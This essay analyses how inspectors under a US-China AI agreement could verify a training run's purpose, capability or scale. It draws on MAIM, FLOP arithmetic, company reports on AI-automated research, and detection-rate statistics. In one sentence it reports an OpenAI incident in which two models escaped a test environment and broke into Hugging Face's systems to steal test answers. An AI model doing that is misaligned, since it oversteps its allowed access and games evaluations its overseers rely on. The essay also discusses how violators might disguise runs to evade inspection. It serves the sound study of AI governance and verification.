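# Purpose, capability or scale: what can be verified about dual-use AI training

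## The question inspectors would be asked about a training run

Many proposals for managing the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) would forbid some of the computing that produces new AI models and allow the rest. Inspectors would then have to distinguish the forbidden computing from the permitted, reliably enough that a rival government accepts their findings. An early and blunt statement of this task appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which asked governments in March 2025 to "Distinguish Between Destabilizing AI Projects and Acceptable Use". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. The paper urges states to be open enough about their data centers that nobody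 attacks one that merely runs AI services for consumers.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Suppose one state races to build superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. If the state loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. So the rivals will sabotage the project before it finishes, and a state that expects this has little reason to start. The sabotage starts with espionage, then escalates to insiders tampering with training data and hackers quietly degrading the training. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation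 between the AI superpowers, without any treaty.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can expect to lose its project to sabotage if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk". That belief could be false, which is why they call for inspections. The threat of sabotage gives each side leverage to demand inspections, so that it need not rely on spies alone. They compare the arrangement to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were hiding no missile deployments. They also raise the possibility of having AI systems do the inspecting.

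The passage offers no test for distinguishing one kind of project from the other, and the comparison with Open Skies understates the difficulty. An observer can recognize a missile from the air, but a data center training a "destabilizing" model can hold the same chips in the same racks as one training next year's consumer assistant. When Hendrycks and colleagues describe what would be destabilizing, they cite bids for a monopoly on power and AI research that runs without people, which are matters of what somebody intends or will later do. They do acknowledge the difficulty, listing "adapt verification measures as AI evolves" among "wicked" problems, which have ambiguous requirements and no final solution.

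### What happens in a training run

The AI models at issue consist of a very large number of numerical values, called weights, and a procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. A training run is one continuous computation that sets or changes the weights.

Pretraining is the first stage and usually the most general. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens from books, web pages and computer code. Knowledge of grammar, chemistry and programming all helps with the prediction, so the model learns some of each.

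Post-training follows pretraining and shapes the model for particular tasks and behaviour. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers, or set it problems and adjust the weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. Inference is running the trained model to get output. Answering a customer's question about a tax form is inference, and so is writing code for an engineer to use in training the next model. General-purpose AI chips can do pretraining, post-training and inference.

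In automated AI research, AI systems design, code and test new AI systems with little or no human direction. A model is dual-use when it serves both permitted and forbidden ends. For example, a model that writes good software for a bank might also be able to write an AI laboratory's software.

The usual measure of a training run's size is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. (Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, which invites confusion.) Since the argument is easier to follow with a definite case, take a company that trains a new general-purpose model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. The company describes it as the basis for its next assistant. A rival government suspects that the company wants an automated AI researcher. Call this the example run. Its size is the product of the number of chips, their rated speed, the share of that speed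 the run puts to use, and the time:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 40% × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The calculation assumes 40% of that speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and some of them break. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds.

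An inspector could estimate most of these figures without examining the computation itself. Chips can be counted, their model number gives the rated speed, and electricity use shows roughly when they were busy. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s would draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Utilisation is less certain. Over the same 90 days, these chips would perform 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%.

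Inspectors can also estimate the computation from the size of the model and its training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the example run would be enough to train a model with a trillion weights on roughly 52 trillion tokens. If the company declares a model and a body of data that would need only a tenth of the computation its chips performed, the inspector can ask about the discrepancy. But neither calculation takes into account what the model is for.

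### From a policy goal to a claim someone can check

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification in the broadest sense, as the ability of one party to attest to what another party does. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues, uses a sense that is more useful to the drafter of an agreement. The paper, published on November 24, 2026 by the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists, examines how the goals of AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims". In this sense, verification starts with the wording of those claims, well before an inspector arrives.

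Inspectors cannot check whether a goal such as "no state should race to superintelligence" is being met. They can check claims such as "this building held 100,000 chips of this model between March 1 and May 29" or "the model failed these forty research tasks when we tested it on June 3". The hard part is choosing claims that reflect the goal, because a claim can be checkable and still have little to do with the original concern.

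Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches, which they regard as complementary, and they say that the mechanisms vary in maturity. The names line up roughly with methods on the UN board's list:

- Oversight-based verification corresponds to audits, in which people with some access to a developer examine what it has done.
- Proof-based verification corresponds to records that are hard to falsify, possibly with the help of cryptography.
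- Infrastructure-based verification corresponds to checks that rest on the computing hardware itself, such as chips or attached devices that report on how the machines are running.

The UN board lists several claims that could be verified now or soon, including the amount of computing power and its division between training and inference, the location of the hardware, the origin of the training data, and whether a developer carried out the safety tests it had promised. The board is much less hopeful about looking inside a model, and warns that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, "even by their own developers". It also says that verification could cover a system's application, such as whether it is used in health care or the military. This is the closest item to verifying purpose, but it applies to systems already in use, while the example run is at an earlier stage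 and has no users yet.

The object of verification is the property that a rule forbids or limits, and that an inspector must therefore establish. There are four main candidates for this property, and an example of each shows how they differ.

| Type of rule | Specimen | What the inspector must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose rule | No party shall train a model in order to automate AI research. | Why the developer is doing the run |
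| Capability rule | No party shall train a model that can do AI research without human direction, whatever the model is for. | What the model can do |
| Scale rule | No party shall use more than 10^26 FLOP in a training run without a licence. | How much computation the run uses |
| Activity rule | No party shall let AI systems design, code and test new AI systems unless a person approves each experiment. | How people and AI systems divide the research work |

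Without a licence, the example run breaks the scale rule at three times the limit, whatever the company plans to do with the model. Whether it breaks the purpose rule depends entirely on those plans. The capability rule can't be applied until there is a finished or partly trained model to test. If human engineers designed the run and approved its experiments, it doesn't break the activity rule, which would apply only once someone set the finished model to work on its successor.

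Actual proposals combine these criteria. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training through FLOP thresholds and AI chip tracking, and would also restrict dangerous AI research. Verification is central to the draft because the parties do not trust each other. Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in voluntary pauses, and they too argue that a treaty without verification would be "toothless", since each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. Credible inspections are therefore needed by those who would rely on a treaty as well as those who would rely on sabotage.

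That inspector can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which is judging a permitted run to be forbidden, and a miss, which is judging a forbidden run to be permitted. Under a licensing treaty, a false alarm might delay a company by some months and cost it a great deal of money. Under MAIM, it might lead to an attack on the power supply of a data center that was training a homework helper. Under either, a miss allows whatever the rule was supposed to prevent. Any rule can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, and its merits depend a good deal on how much one increases as the other falls.

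### Why the question is live

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that appeared on July 28, 2026. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build such tools. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause and that, in his view, the companies want to have the option.

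The statement is careful and a little vague, as Nolan remarks, but it does specify what should be paced, "the frontier of automated AI development". The worry is that AI systems will design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Pacing that work would be closer to a rule about an activity than to a limit on size. The timing had much to do with an accident that OpenAI had disclosed, in which two of its models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Experts also told Nolan that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies have a commercial reason to want an outsider who can verify that all of them are slowing at once.

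In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which outside experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Such commitments do not bind governments, and they reassure a foreign government only as far as it can see that the companies are keeping them.

The two governments continued their own talks on AI safety in the same month, with a more modest aim. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then held a three-day summit in Washington, after which both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents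 and hold a dialogue on AI in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reported these plans but judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

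The two governments' versions of the announcement differed even in what they called the technology. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese State Council's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes next to the American one, uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless in a communiqué, but in a rule that inspectors had to apply, a disagreement over what to call the regulated technology would be an early warning of trouble.

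The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The one substantive result was an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as Bessent described it in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This rule covers how armed forces use AI, so an inspector could watch all 90 days of the example run without learning whether anyone was following the rule. On these accounts neither summit produced a limit on training, so neither government has yet had to say what its inspectors would look for.

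## How one pretraining run serves both products and automated AI research

A company planning the example run has to collect text, design the model, write the training program and decide what to do with the trained weights. A company that wants an automated AI researcher has to follow the same steps in the same order, and would have reason to choose differently at only some of them.

| Step | To sell an assistant | To automate AI research |
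|---|---|---|
| Collect and mix the data | Web pages, books and code, with extra text in customers' languages | Web pages, books and code, with extra machine-learning papers and records of experiments |
| Choose the model's size | Small enough to answer millions of customers cheaply | Small enough to run thousands of copies cheaply |
| Set the pretraining objective | Predict the next token | Predict the next token |
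| Post-train | Helpful answers, office work, coding problems | Coding problems, faster training programs, reproducing published results |
| Put the model to work | Connect it to customers' files and applications | Connect it to the company's own code and chips |

Most of the differences between training for products and training for automated AI research come after the 90 days of pretraining. The pretraining data differs only slightly. If half a million machine-learning papers exist and each runs to 15,000 tokens, together they make 7.5 billion tokens, about 0.014% of the 52 trillion that the example run could use. A company selling an assistant would probably include them anyway, since some of its customers are machine-learning engineers. Code makes up a much larger share of the data, and both companies want as much good code as they can get. The company selling an assistant wants it because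 programmers pay for coding tools, and the company automating AI research wants it because AI experiments are programs.

### Why the training objective has no place for a purpose

During pretraining, the software adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the loss. For a stretch of text with T tokens, it is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and Σ adds up the terms for all T tokens. If the model gave the right token a probability of 25%, that token contributes 1.39 to the sum (using natural logarithms). If an adjustment to the weights raises the probability to 50%, the contribution falls to 0.69.

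The pretraining calculation uses only tokens and weights, so it applies the same arithmetic to a sentence from a tax guide and a line from a program that trains neural networks. If the company labeled the run "for our consumer assistant" in a comment in its training script, the comment would have no effect on the weights.

The choice of training data changes a model's weights. A company that tripled the share of machine-learning code in that data would probably get a model somewhat better at AI research, and it would also get a better coding tool to sell.

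The two companies differ more clearly in post-training, where developers choose which behaviour to reward. A company that wants an automated researcher might give the model thousands of slow training programs and reward it for making them faster, which would be of little use in preparing a model to answer tax questions. But both companies would also do a great deal of post-training on ordinary programming problems, and either could delay the specialised training until long after an inspector had watched the pretraining run finish.

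### Companies use the models they sell to do their research

AI companies have published a good deal in 2026 about how much of their work their own models do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, gives the figures for its Claude models and the methods behind them.

By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit and run programs. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their value. In March the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times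 as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because the evaluation group METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

On the research side, Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold figure should not be taken as the gain on a real training run. Comparing the models with each other and with the human is more informative.

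That test has a fixed goal, but in another project Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the strong model's performance when trained under weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models the size Anthropic sells.

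The company also tried to measure its models' research judgement. It picked 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The judge preferred the suggestions of Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But on a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

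OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still steer the work. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

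Google has published less detail. In April, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). That figure covers new code across Google, so it is only loosely comparable with Anthropic's share. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

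All of these figures come from companies that gain from making their products look powerful. OpenAI repeats the 3.1 workdays in an essay for customers, as an example of what its agents can do for a business. Outsiders have trouble checking them. When METR went inside Anthropic to measure the acceleration, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But the case for a shared model doesn't depend on the size of the acceleration, because Claude would still be a commercial product that does AI research even if it made Anthropic's researchers only 1.5 times as productive.

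The evidence that the same models serve both products and AI research is strong, because the companies name the products. Opus 4.5 was on sale while Anthropic was testing its research judgement. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code to build the next Claude, but it is also a mass-market tool, and Anthropic analysed sessions from about 235,000 of its users between October 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that every department at the company, including Legal and Recruiting, now uses Codex, its equivalent of Claude Code, as its main AI tool. Codex produces 99.8% of the text and code that staff generate with the company's AI. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use of Codex rose 56-fold in the research department and 13-fold in the legal department.

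It is harder to find out how each company divides its computing between customers and its own researchers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists this breakdown among the facts about automated research that US law barely requires companies to disclose.

### What a developer intends, what a run optimises, and how people use the model

The "purpose" of a training run can mean any of three things, each settled at a different time, if at all.

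People who speak of a training run's purpose may mean what the developer intends. Intentions exist before the run, in plans, budgets and people's heads, and are often mixed. The Information reported that OpenAI had concentrated on its models' coding ability partly because coding could help automate researchers' own tasks. Coding tools also bring in money. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, described the whole industry's spending as a bet on AI that improves itself, and conceded that today's revenue could not justify it, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. On that account, an ordinary-looking commercial run is already partly intended to automate research. Intentions can also change, since a board can approve a run for one reason and later value it for another.

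They may mean what the run optimises. For pretraining, that is the loss on a particular mixture of text, and for post-training it is whatever the developer chose to reward. This is the most definite of the three meanings, because the training program has to specify it exactly. The company sets it at the launch of each stage and can revise it partway through by changing the data or the rewards. But an inspector with a complete and accurate copy of the pretraining program would learn that the company was optimising next-token prediction, which is true of both companies in the table.

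Or they may mean how people use the model. Use mostly begins after the run ends, though it can begin sooner. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it sells, as "instrumental in creating itself" because the team used early versions to debug the model's training and diagnose its test results. Anthropic's chart of its engineers' output marks both when staff got Mythos Preview and when it was later released, so for a while the model's main users were the people working on its successors.

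A model's use can also change without any change to its weights. Suppose the example run goes from March 1 to May 29 and the company releases its assistant on June 15. On June 16 an engineer gives the same weights access to the company's training code and an instruction to find a faster way to train the next model. A checksum of the weights (a short number computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file) would be the same on both days, because the company has changed only the instruction and the access. An inspector who certified on May 29 that this was a commercial run would have been right about both the plans and the program, but the model would be doing AI research 18 days later.

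This causes trouble for the specimen purpose rule, which forbids training a model in order to automate AI research. If the company intended to build an assistant and changed its mind on June 16, it has not broken the rule, even though the rule was meant to prevent this result. The rule could be extended to cover using a model as well as training it, but then inspectors would have to monitor inference for as long as the weights exist. Mixed intentions cause a different problem. If any intention to automate research counts as a breach, the rule forbids the main training runs of OpenAI, which has announced that goal and a target date. If a breach requires that automating research be the only intention, a company can comply by also selling the model.

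### Could a developer train the commercial ability without the research ability?

The argument so far assumes that a model good enough to sell will also be good at AI research. If developers could leave the research ability out, a treaty could require them to, and keeping it in would reveal a run's purpose. A similar approach has worked for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models had little knowledge of the removed subjects but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated ones. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on as much as 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

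There are three reasons to doubt that this would carry over to AI research.

The skills needed for AI research overlap with those that customers want, because AI research is largely software work. Dangerous biology, by contrast, is a small subject with its own vocabulary, and hardly any customers would miss it if it were filtered out of the training data. IFP divides the ability to do AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the skill of deciding which experiments are worth trying. It judges that models' gains in general software engineering appear to carry over to the engineering that AI research needs. Even if a developer filtered out every machine-learning paper, the model would still know how to find a bug, speed up a slow program and run a test, and filtering out those skills too would ruin the product.

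Filtering also removes knowledge better than it removes skill. The biology models could use information given in the prompt, and an AI company could likewise give its internal documents to a model trained without papers on neural networks.

The last concerns who is trying to undo the filter. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to stop outsiders with modest resources from tampering with a model they had downloaded. Under a treaty, the developer has the motive to restore the ability, and it owns the chips. Training the example run's trillion-weight model on another 300 million tokens takes 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token. At the pace of the original run, 100,000 chips would finish that in 45 seconds and a hundred times as much text in 75 minutes. Larger models may resist such retraining more or less than small ones do, but the developer would have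 enough compute to keep trying.

A better case for separability rests on research taste. Customers arguably pay mainly for engineering, so a treaty might be able to leave engineering alone and forbid training for taste. Current models are, to some extent, better at engineering than at research taste. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. Anthropic's result on the 127 strong human choices suggests a similar weakness.

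But these are gaps in what models can do so far, and nobody trained the models to lack research taste. The gaps also don't divide neatly between commercial and research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents passed 79% of checks on training runs, which are clearly AI research work, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. Customers would also pay for taste, since a drug company choosing its next experiment needs much the same judgement. Anthropic expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to transfer to the rest of science.

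Specialists disagree about how special AI research is. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), records that some observers see AI's growing part in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. If the second group is right, there may be no distinct ability to remove.

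Companies do separate uses after pretraining. In September 2026, Google released two versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash built on the same underlying model, a general one for everyone and a cybersecurity one for vetted defenders (Vellum, *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*). A company could do the same with AI research by selling a version that declines such work and keeping one that does it. That might be a sensible precaution against outsiders, but an inspector would learn nothing from it about the pretraining run, since both versions would come from the same run.

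No one appears to have reproduced O'Brien and colleagues' biology result for AI research. A convincing demonstration would need two models trained with equal computation, one of them on data without any AI research. The filtered model would have to match the other on ordinary software jobs but do much worse on research tasks, even after its developer had made a serious effort to teach it those tasks. Whoever built the filter would first have to decide what counts as AI research, which is difficult because some ordinary commercial software also trains models, such as a bank's program for predicting which borrowers will default.

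## When evidence can tell two purposes apart

During the 90 days of the example run, a company building an assistant and a company building an automated AI researcher would do much the same things. An inspector has to use whatever differences remain to decide whether the run's purpose is permitted or forbidden. The same statistical limit applies to how well a human inspector, a spy agency or an AI system can do this.

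Suppose the inspector gathers some evidence and then either flags the run or clears it. The detection rate is the probability of flagging a run whose purpose is forbidden. The false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging a run whose purpose is permitted. Neither rate means much without the other. An inspector who flags every run detects every violation, but the inspection is useless because every permitted run is flagged too.

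The likelihood ratio measures the worth of a single finding. It is the probability of that finding if the purpose is forbidden, divided by its probability if the purpose is permitted. A ratio of 1 means that the finding is no help. Suppose an inspector looks at the tasks a company uses in post-training, and the probabilities are as follows (the figures are invented):

| Tasks in post-training | If permitted | If forbidden | Likelihood ratio |
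|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly customers' work | 70% | 30% | 0.43 |
| A mixture | 25% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Mostly speeding up training programs | 5% | 30% | 6 |

If the inspector flags only companies in the bottom row, the detection rate is 30% and the false-alarm rate 5%, a difference of 25 percentage points. Flagging the bottom two rows gives 70% and 30%, a difference of 40 points. Flagging all three gives 100% and 100%, a difference of zero. No other policy does better than 40 points, which is an instance of a general bound:

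detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ ½ × Σ |Q(e) − P(e)|

Here P(e) is the probability of finding e if the purpose is permitted, Q(e) is its probability if the purpose is forbidden, and Σ sums over all possible findings. The right-hand side is called the total variation distance. It is 0 when each finding is as likely under one purpose as under the other, and 1 when no finding could occur under both. In the table it is (40 + 15 + 25) / 2 = 40 percentage points, or 0.4.

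The bound follows because the difference between the two rates is the sum of Q(e) − P(e) over the findings that lead to a flag. That sum is largest when the inspector flags every finding that is more probable under the forbidden purpose and no others, and it then equals the total variation distance. Better analysis can bring the inspector closer to the bound but can't exceed it without new evidence.

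If the evidence is identical under both purposes, the distance is zero and the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. An inspector who examines the data center and flags a tenth of all runs then does no better than one who flags a tenth at random.

Evidence can give clear answers to other questions about computing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current that an AI chip drew while idle, during inference and during training. A statistical model fitted only to measurements from the permitted work, idling and inference, flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches of forbidden training, even when the operator tried to disguise them. But the company in the example run admits to training, and the current wouldn't show what the training is for. Good records have a similar limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually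 Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check that the work an operator declares matches the data that went in and out of its cluster, but leaves open whether the declared work complies with any rule.

### Forty runs, one of them forbidden

When violations are rare, even a good test can flag mostly permitted runs. Suppose that companies carry out 40 large runs a year, one of which has a forbidden purpose, and that inspectors detect 80% of violations but wrongly flag 10% of permitted runs. In an average year they flag 0.8 forbidden runs and 3.9 of the 39 permitted ones, so the chance that a flagged run is forbidden is 0.8 / 4.7, or about 17%.

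Now suppose that the violator learns what the inspectors look for and imitates a commercial run, so that the detection rate falls to 12%.

| | No imitation | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 12% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 8 | 1.2 |
| Chance that a flagged run is forbidden | 17% | 3% |
| Chance that a cleared run is forbidden | 0.6% | 2.4% |

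Before any inspection, a given run has a 2.5% chance of being forbidden. With imitation, a flag raises that chance to 3% and a clearance lowers it to 2.4%. Governments therefore learn almost nothing from the inspections, which still produce nearly four false accusations a year.

More evidence can help, because the likelihood ratios of independent findings multiply. The odds start at 1 to 39. A flag with a ratio of 8 makes them 8 to 39, and a second, independent flag of the same quality makes them 64 to 39, a probability of 62%. But independence is hard to achieve. Two inspectors who read the same misleading memo have only one piece of evidence, and a violator who has prepared for one kind of test has probably prepared for the other.

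### Features that are expensive to imitate

A violator partly chooses what evidence a training run will produce, so an inspector can't assume, as a doctor testing for a disease usually can, that nobody has shaped the evidence to get around the test.

A violator will imitate a permitted run whenever this costs less than it saves. Suppose a company would lose $5 billion in delays and idle chips if inspectors flagged its run. Cutting the chance of a flag from 80% to 12% would save it $3.4 billion on average, so it would pay up to that much for the disguise. Most obvious disguises cost far less. A label in the training script is free, a business plan for a consumer assistant takes someone a few weeks to write, and extra text in customers' languages uses a small part of the training budget. Once violators adopt these features as often as honest companies do, the features have a likelihood ratio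 of 1 and inspectors can ignore them.

Evidence is still informative when a violator can't copy it without giving up much of what it wanted. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of arms control by Vaynman and Volpe, gives the example of navies, which could once make a metal warship look like a merchant vessel only through substantial modifications that made it a worse warship. Similarly, a company that wanted an automated researcher would defeat the point of building one if it kept the finished model away from the company's own code and chips. A company that verifiably did so would therefore be giving strong evidence that it had a different purpose.

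Honest AI companies would find this a heavy burden too, because they use the models they sell for their own research. Few would give that up just to reassure an inspector. A burdensome feature separates violators from honest companies only if the burden is much greater for violators. Selling the model to the public does not separate them at all, because it earns the violator money.

### What conduct can show about ends

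Auditors of personal data have a similar problem, because privacy law often limits the purposes for which an organisation may use people's data. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) worked out what an auditor can conclude from a record of someone's actions. By their definition, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. The auditor models the situation as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and a score for how well each action serves the purpose. The auditor then works out every course of action that an ideal planner with the permitted purpose might take, excluding those with superfluous steps, and checks whether the recorded actions match one of them.

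In their example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays, and may send patients' records there only for treatment. In the model, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise the physician needs the private practice's test, which works 80% of the time. If the X-ray was enough and the physician sent the record anyway, the auditor has found a violation, because sending it did nothing for the diagnosis. If the X-ray was not enough, sending the record was right for the patient, but a physician who cared only about the fee would have sent it too, so the physician has "tenable deniability".

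Someone's conduct can disprove a claim that they acted only for a permitted purpose, but Tschantz and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to prove such a claim, because some other purpose will usually explain the same conduct. An auditor can, however, show compliance with a rule that forbids one particular purpose if the conduct could not have been part of any good plan for achieving it.

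The specimen rule against training a model to automate AI research has this second form. To clear the example run, an inspector would have to show that nobody who wanted an automated researcher would have trained this model, yet a general model that is good at software is just what such a person would train. An inspector has a better chance of refuting a cover story. A company's claim that it was making a consumer assistant would be hard to defend if it spent all of its post-training on speeding up training programs and had no plans to give any customer access.

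Tschantz and colleagues offer the consolation that someone whose conduct fits the permitted purpose is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. That is reasonable in the hospital example, where the patient needed the test, but it is much less comforting for a training run, because the company can use the same weights for AI research after the inspectors leave.

Purpose is even harder to identify when an activity has more than one. Tschantz and colleagues describe a traveller from Philadelphia with a business meeting in New York and a conference lecture in Washington. The traveller would have driven to either event alone, which is cheaper, but flies because there is no time to drive to both. The conference's auditor could object that the flight to Washington was not for the lecture, since the traveller would have driven there if not for the meeting. Large training runs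 could easily be like this. Suppose expected sales alone would justify training on 50,000 chips, the hope of automating research alone would also justify 50,000, and only the two together justify 100,000. A run on 100,000 chips would then depend on both motives, so neither could be singled out as the purpose of the run.

Their practical advice is to write rules about conduct, with the purpose in mind. A hospital can forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion, without having to find out what the physician wanted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes a similar approach. It describes a direct ban on dangerous AI development as "currently intractable", because people understand the dangers too poorly, and instead proposes checking that chips are not being used for large training runs.

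Even the ability to refute a cover story depends on assuming that the person under audit plans well. A physician who sent off a perfectly clear X-ray might just be bad at the job. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this objection goes. They divide the explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The behaviour π is the result:

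p(R) = π

An observer sees a person's behaviour, π, and wants to know their reward function, R. The first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This can be proved in one line by choosing a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

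Armstrong and Mindermann find that an observer cannot work out what a person wants just by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by rote, or wants only to do exactly what they did. It is also about as simple to describe someone who competently pursues a goal as someone who pursues the opposite goal and always picks the worst option, since the second description needs little more than two extra minus signs. These results depend on measuring program length in a reasonable language, and the claim that sensible explanations are more complicated than absurd ones rests more on argument than on proof.

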